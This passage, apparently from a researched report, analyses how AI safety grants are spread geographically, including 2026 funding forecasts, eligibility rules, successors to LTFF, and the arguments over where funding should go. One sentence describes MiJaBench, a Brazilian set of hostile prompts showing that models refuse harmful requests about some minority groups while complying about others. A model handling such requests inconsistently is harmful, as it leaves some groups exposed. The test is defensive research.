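Counting grants rather than money also makes the combined result depend less on Coefficient. Coefficient, SFF and Manifund together funded 464 grants or projects in 2025, and exactly half were Coefficient's. If the shares in the table hold for all of them, about 10% went abroad. This figure is a better guide than the 3% to how often a foreign group gets any support, but a worse guide to how much of the field's budget is abroad. It also leaves out Longview and Macroscopic, whose money is included in the 3%, because their numbers of grants are not public.

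### How much staff time the money buys

A share of dollars understates the share of work when salaries abroad are lower. If s is the share of money abroad, and k is the cost of employing someone there divided by the cost in the United States or Britain, then:

share of staff time = (s ÷ k) ÷ (s ÷ k + 1 − s)

With s at 3.0%, the foreign share of staff time is 3.0% if k is 1 and 5.8% if k is 0.5. Koskinen's pay figures for Japan and the United States imply a k of about 0.5. LTFF's grant to WhiteBox Research in Manila works out at $43,000 per full-time person per year, including other costs. Compared with Koskinen's figures for American salaries, that gives a k of about 0.35. If all foreign costs were that low, 3.0% of the money would buy 8.1% of the staff time.

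Three quarters of the central estimate is for continental Europe, where a researcher in Geneva or Zürich may cost as much as one in London. Applying a k of 0.8 to the whole foreign total would give 3.7%. The correction therefore matters more for Africa and much of Asia than for the combined figure. It would be largest for a group such as the ILINA Program in Kenya, but no figures for its pay are public.

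Salaries are also only part of a budget. Computing time costs about the same in Nairobi as in Berkeley, and flights to conferences may cost more. Suppose pay is 70% of an American group's budget, and a foreign group of the same size pays half the American salaries but the same for everything else. The foreign group's total costs are then 65% of the American group's, and 3.0% of the money pays for 4.5% of the staff time.

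Higher spending per person in the United States and Britain could widen the gap. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and for higher salaries to compete for talent. If a laboratory in Berkeley doubled its salaries to keep its researchers, the share of money going to other countries would shrink, even if nobody there lost a job.

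## 2026: larger sums and the dispute over where they should go

The main funders expect to give roughly $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, about three times the $573 million counted for 2025 (own calculation). Countries outside the United States and the United Kingdom could therefore receive more money even if their share fell. The central estimate of what they received in 2025, $17.4 million, was 3% of that year's total but would be about 1% of $1.8 billion.

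| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Its own statement |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Guess from $130 million already planned |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Job advertisement |
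| SFF | $34 million | $64 million | Announced total of the main round, which far exceeded the planned $14 million to $28 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | Middle of the range for its first round |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Rough estimate |

Coefficient Giving's figures are the most reliable. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. Longview's figure is much less reliable. The running total on its website rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of the year, and doubling that rise assumes that the second half will be the same.

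The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its grants are separate from the company's research budget, so they can count as philanthropy, but many may not be for AI safety. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes a programme with four parts: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only the work on model safety clearly fits the definition used here. If half of the expected $250 million counts, the total for all funders falls to about $1.7 billion.

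Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Semafor expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for this money, so how they choose recipients could matter even more in a few years.

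### Very large grants

Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Together these come to $298 million, or nearly 30% of the year's $1 billion total.

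Grants of this size make it harder to maintain the share of funding that goes outside the United States and the United Kingdom. If all three recipients are American or British, Coefficient would have to send 3.7% of its other money outside the two countries to match the 2.6% estimated for 2025.

One large grant could have the opposite effect. Coefficient gave an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. If the institute is in Canada, this grant is four times the highest estimate of what Canada received in 2025.

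### What funders say about location

Coefficient Giving accepts applications from abroad but sets no target for them. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was open to individuals and organisations from any country. It warned that organisations without charitable status under American law would need extra checks, and that local rules on receiving foreign money might cause delays.

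In the same call, Coefficient said it wanted research led by someone with a track record, and that it generally preferred applicants working with a think tank, university laboratory or similar institution. A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year. It expected smaller projects to try other funders first.

That threshold excludes most new groups abroad. Eleven of the fifteen first grants to national and regional groups listed earlier for 2022 to 2024 were below $200,000. Coefficient can fund such a group once it has grown, but someone else usually has to fund its first year.

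Coefficient is seeking founders for ambitious AI safety organisations through its newer call, Project Tailwind. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient Giving can generally support work outside the United States, though payment may take longer and come with more requirements. Founders don't need a registered organisation to get the first level of funding, which removes one obstacle for people abroad, but that level starts at $200,000.

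Zaremba's essay sets no geographic priority for the OpenAI Foundation's safety grants. The foundation's first open call was for community groups in the United States rather than for AI safety. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million for 208 organisations.

Coefficient does single out poorer countries in another AI-related programme. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10 million to $30 million call for work to ensure that advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries. Most of this money would fall outside AI safety philanthropy, but even $10 million is about 14 times the $705,000 identified for AI safety in Asia, Africa and Latin America in 2025. Coefficient can evidently design a programme around those countries when it aims to improve their residents' welfare.

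### Who is allowed to apply

The formal rules matter most for individuals, companies and anyone in a country that the United States regards as hostile.

| Programme | Applicants abroad | Individuals | Usual grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI governance call (closed) | Any country, with extra checks | Yes | $200,000 to $2 million a year at first |
| Project Tailwind | Generally yes, sometimes with delays | Yes, at the first level | $200,000 or more |
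| SFF, 2026 | Charities in most countries; companies mainly in four | Only with a fiscal sponsor | Not specified |
| Lightcone Commons | Yes, unless a donor objects | Yes | Not specified |
| Transformative AI Fund | Not specified | Yes | $10,000 to $150,000 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't list the countries that its rule against "adversarial" nations covers. The rule shouldn't be a problem for charities in Brazil, India or Kenya, but it probably would be for those in China or Russia. Companies outside the four approved countries face stricter conditions, which may include making their software open source.

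According to SFF's rules, over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Granted AI, cited earlier, wrongly reported that over 95% of all applicants receive one automatically. The speculation grant is therefore a real barrier, and SFF does not publish how many applicants do not receive one. Groups in Brazil or South Korea may have applied and been turned away before any recommender considered them.

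Paying people abroad involves legal fees and delays, but they don't seem large enough to explain why only about 3% of the money goes there. Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform, handles the contracts and payments for a 3% fee, which would be $1,260 on a grant of $42,000, the average at LTFF. Coefficient's median payment time in 2024 was only 18 days longer for foreign nonprofits than for American ones. These figures leave out the time staff spend on unusual cases and the applicants who give up when they read the requirements.

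### Small grants after LTFF

New groups abroad have often started with small grants. The main source of these, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), closed in August 2026 after giving just under $35 million in total. Its managers wanted to work on other things and thought other funders now supported many of the same kinds of projects.

Legal risk was another reason. LTFF was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and some of the grants its managers liked best were awkward for a charity to make. These grants, which included payments to individuals and companies and support for work close to political advocacy, took up a disproportionate amount of time. An applicant working alone in a country with no AI safety organisation needs an individual grant.

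The managers divided what was left between two successors. Up to three quarters was to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and the rest to the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million. That would pay for about 24 grants of LTFF's average size. It is far less than $35 million, but nearly as much as the $1.2 million LTFF gave in 2025.

EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund offers grants year-round to individuals, new organisations and new projects. Unlike LTFF, it has full-time staff. Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, which supports work in Asia and Europe. Lundin also co-founded Impact Academy, one of the Scandinavian recipients in SFF's 2024 round, and so may know more about groups outside the usual centres than most grantmakers do, though a fund of this size can't support many of them.

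*Lightcone Commons* announced a much larger first round of $15 million to $25 million, with money from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, LTFF and others, and planned a new round every three months. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and can also recommend people who never applied. Donors rank projects or evaluators, and the software divides the cost when several donors want the same grant.

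This should help some applicants abroad, because applicants don't need American charitable status and one application can reach many donors. The organisers also imported live applications from LTFF and Manifund. But donors can restrict the kinds of recipient they support, so an applicant who is eligible for the platform may not be eligible for most of its money.

The evaluators' pay may also work against small groups. They earn 2% of the money given on their recommendation, or $40,000 on a $2 million grant and $840 on a $42,000 one. Checking an unknown group in another country could easily take longer than checking a famous one in Berkeley. The fee on a small grant would pay for little of that time, though evaluators may care more about doing good than about their fee.

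Other sources of small grants are changing. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which has granted over $3.5 million since 2022 for work on AI, biological and nuclear risks, is closing so that Longview can concentrate on advising major donors. BlueDot Impact, the course provider, began making fast grants in 2026 and planned to give about $4 million.

Lightcone Commons was due to announce its first recommendations by 22 October 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund promised a report before the end of the year. Neither appears to have published results, so it is too early to tell whether the new arrangements have helped applicants abroad.

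### The case for spreading the money more widely

The argument is that grantmakers who have to move a lot of money quickly turn to organisations they already know, and to applicants whose university or employer vouches for them. Someone drafting AI policy in Lagos may do good work and still look unproven because nobody the funder trusts has seen it. Without a grant, that person can't do the full-time work that would make the next application stronger. More money then goes to the same places, even if no grantmaker intends to exclude anyone.

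Coefficient's own hiring appeals describe the shortage of grantmakers' time behind this worry. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) estimates that a new grantmaker would move over $30 million in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million. In the 2025 sample, Coefficient's foreign grants averaged $414,000 and its others $2.2 million. At those averages, moving $30 million would take about 72 foreign grants or 14 of the others. Unless small grants take far less time to investigate, a grantmaker trying to move that much has a strong reason to prefer large, established recipients.

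The post cites four people whom Coefficient hired early in their careers as evidence that newcomers could do the job. A commenter replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Four people are a tiny sample, and an Oxford graduate can still recognise talent in Nairobi. But the exchange suggests why an outsider might doubt that the search is as open in practice as the application form implies.

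A second argument is that leaving regions out makes AI less safe, regardless of whether it is fair. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* points out that advanced AI is already reaching African countries where regulators are weak and few officials know much about its risks. The essay distinguishes the question of who will manage the dangers when systems built elsewhere arrive from the familiar case for using AI to improve farming or medicine.

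This argument also has a technical side, because safeguards tested mainly in English often work less well in languages with little training data, and checking them requires people who speak those languages. In Brazil, researchers at the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, a set of hostile prompts in English and Portuguese aimed at different minority groups. They found that a model might refuse a harmful request about one group and comply with a similar request about another. A laboratory in California could hire Portuguese speakers to run such a test if it realised the test was needed.

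At least one funder agrees that some places get too little funding. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), by the head of Coefficient's AI governance team, lists policy work in "many important but currently neglected countries" among the field's gaps, which it attributes mainly to a lack of promising applications. The funder's critics mainly blame the selection methods.

### The case for concentrating it

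The opposing view is that a grant should go wherever it reduces the most risk, and that the best opportunities are not evenly spread. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, called the United States "plausibly the most important jurisdiction" because the leading AI companies are there. A law that binds those companies affects models used worldwide, while the same law in a country without such companies may affect only how people there use the models.

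Muehlhauser added that other countries sometimes follow the United States. Muehlhauser thought that global regulation was necessary, but that proposals for new international bodies did not yet look both feasible and effective. It might be better for the United States to act first and then persuade other influential countries to join, as it did after restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022. On this reasoning, spending in Washington can also influence policy in Japan or the Netherlands.

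These were personal and tentative opinions, and Muehlhauser also admitted to knowing much less about politics in other countries. That limited knowledge is a good reason for one person to write about American policy, but a weaker reason for a funder to concentrate there, since a funder can hire people who know other countries.

The argument for funding research in the existing hubs is that beginners learn faster beside experienced researchers, and most of the well-known groups are in the San Francisco area and London. A $50,000 stipend may go further in Manila, but that helps little if the recipient spends the year on a problem that a colleague would have ruled out in a week. LTFF's managers paid some promising people to move for roughly this reason.

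Some organisers in poorer countries have urged caution for different reasons. One Brazilian organiser warned in 2023 that amateurish projects could put local officials and professors off the subject for years. Some people recruited into AI safety had emigrated and ended up helping companies build more capable systems. The organiser recommended starting with small educational projects and approaching governments only after gaining experience. This advice fits well with making more small grants, but poorly with suddenly making many large ones.

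### Testing the arguments

It makes sense for much of the policy money to go to the United States, because the leading AI companies are based there. China also has leading AI companies, so by the same reasoning it should be one of the next priorities. But the only money identified for anyone there in 2025 or 2026 is a $502 travel grant. The legal and political obstacles described earlier probably explain this more than any judgement that work in China would achieve little.

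The European Union is a clearer test, because it has legal power over companies based elsewhere. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) notes that in August 2026 the EU AI Office was to become the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI, but that it lacked the staff and methods to test for the right risks. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, chose its grants by how much risk they would reduce, and that led it to Europe.

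Its five grants came to $1.16 million. Going by where recipients operate, $301,600 clearly went abroad, to Future Matters in Berlin, which coordinates about 130 organisations. That is 26% of the money, far above the field's 3%, though five grants are too few to establish a pattern. FAR.AI and Apart Research received another $700,000 to develop tests for the EU AI Office. FAR.AI is based in California, so its $500,000 supports a European regulator without adding to Europe's total. Funders who think EU regulation matters may still decide that an American group is best suited to the work.

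Technical research is less tied to a capital city, so where to fund it depends more on where capable researchers are. Grant lists are a poor guide to this, because organisations tend to grow where funders already pay for them. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, describes a similar feedback loop among countries, in which the country with the leading laboratories gets the most advice on how to be friendly to them, which strengthens its lead. Today's concentration of researchers is good evidence about where a new grantee can find a supervisor, but weaker evidence about where talent would appear if funders looked for it.

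Latin America has AI safety talent but few places to use it. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub has a couple of hundred members, some of whom have published research on monitoring how models reason and on using debates between AI systems to check their answers. Much of this research came from short competitions and volunteer projects. No university in the region is known to have a technical alignment laboratory, and two of the best-known training programmes, Condor Camp in Brazil and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed.

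The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales is often grouped with Latin America, which it studies, but it is based in Spain, so its $212,510 from Open Philanthropy counts as European under the operating-base rule. Reclassifying that funding lowers the high estimate for Latin America in 2025 from $943,000 to about $730,000.

A broad call can attract applicants from many countries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project, and funded 60. With 42 countries represented, at least 40 of the institutions (9%) were outside the United States and Britain, and the real number was probably much higher. The project mixes public and private money, so its grants are not counted here, but the applications weaken the idea that hardly anyone abroad wants to do this research.

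Acceptance rates by country would help show whether grantmakers overlook good applicants abroad, but they wouldn't settle the question. A low rate for Japan could also mean that the applications were weak. The 20 to 25 Japanese applications that Koskinen described are consistent with both explanations. To distinguish between them, a funder could ask specialists to score a sample of research plans without seeing the applicants' names, countries or institutions, then compare the scores with its decisions.

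Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* announces a more active search, with talent scouts, payments for referring successful founders, and more direct outreach. People outside the usual networks have asked for scouting, among other remedies. Whether it reaches them depends on who the scouts are, since people tend to refer others they know. Coefficient also discards submissions that its software flags as AI-generated, which saves staff time but could count against people who use AI to improve their English.
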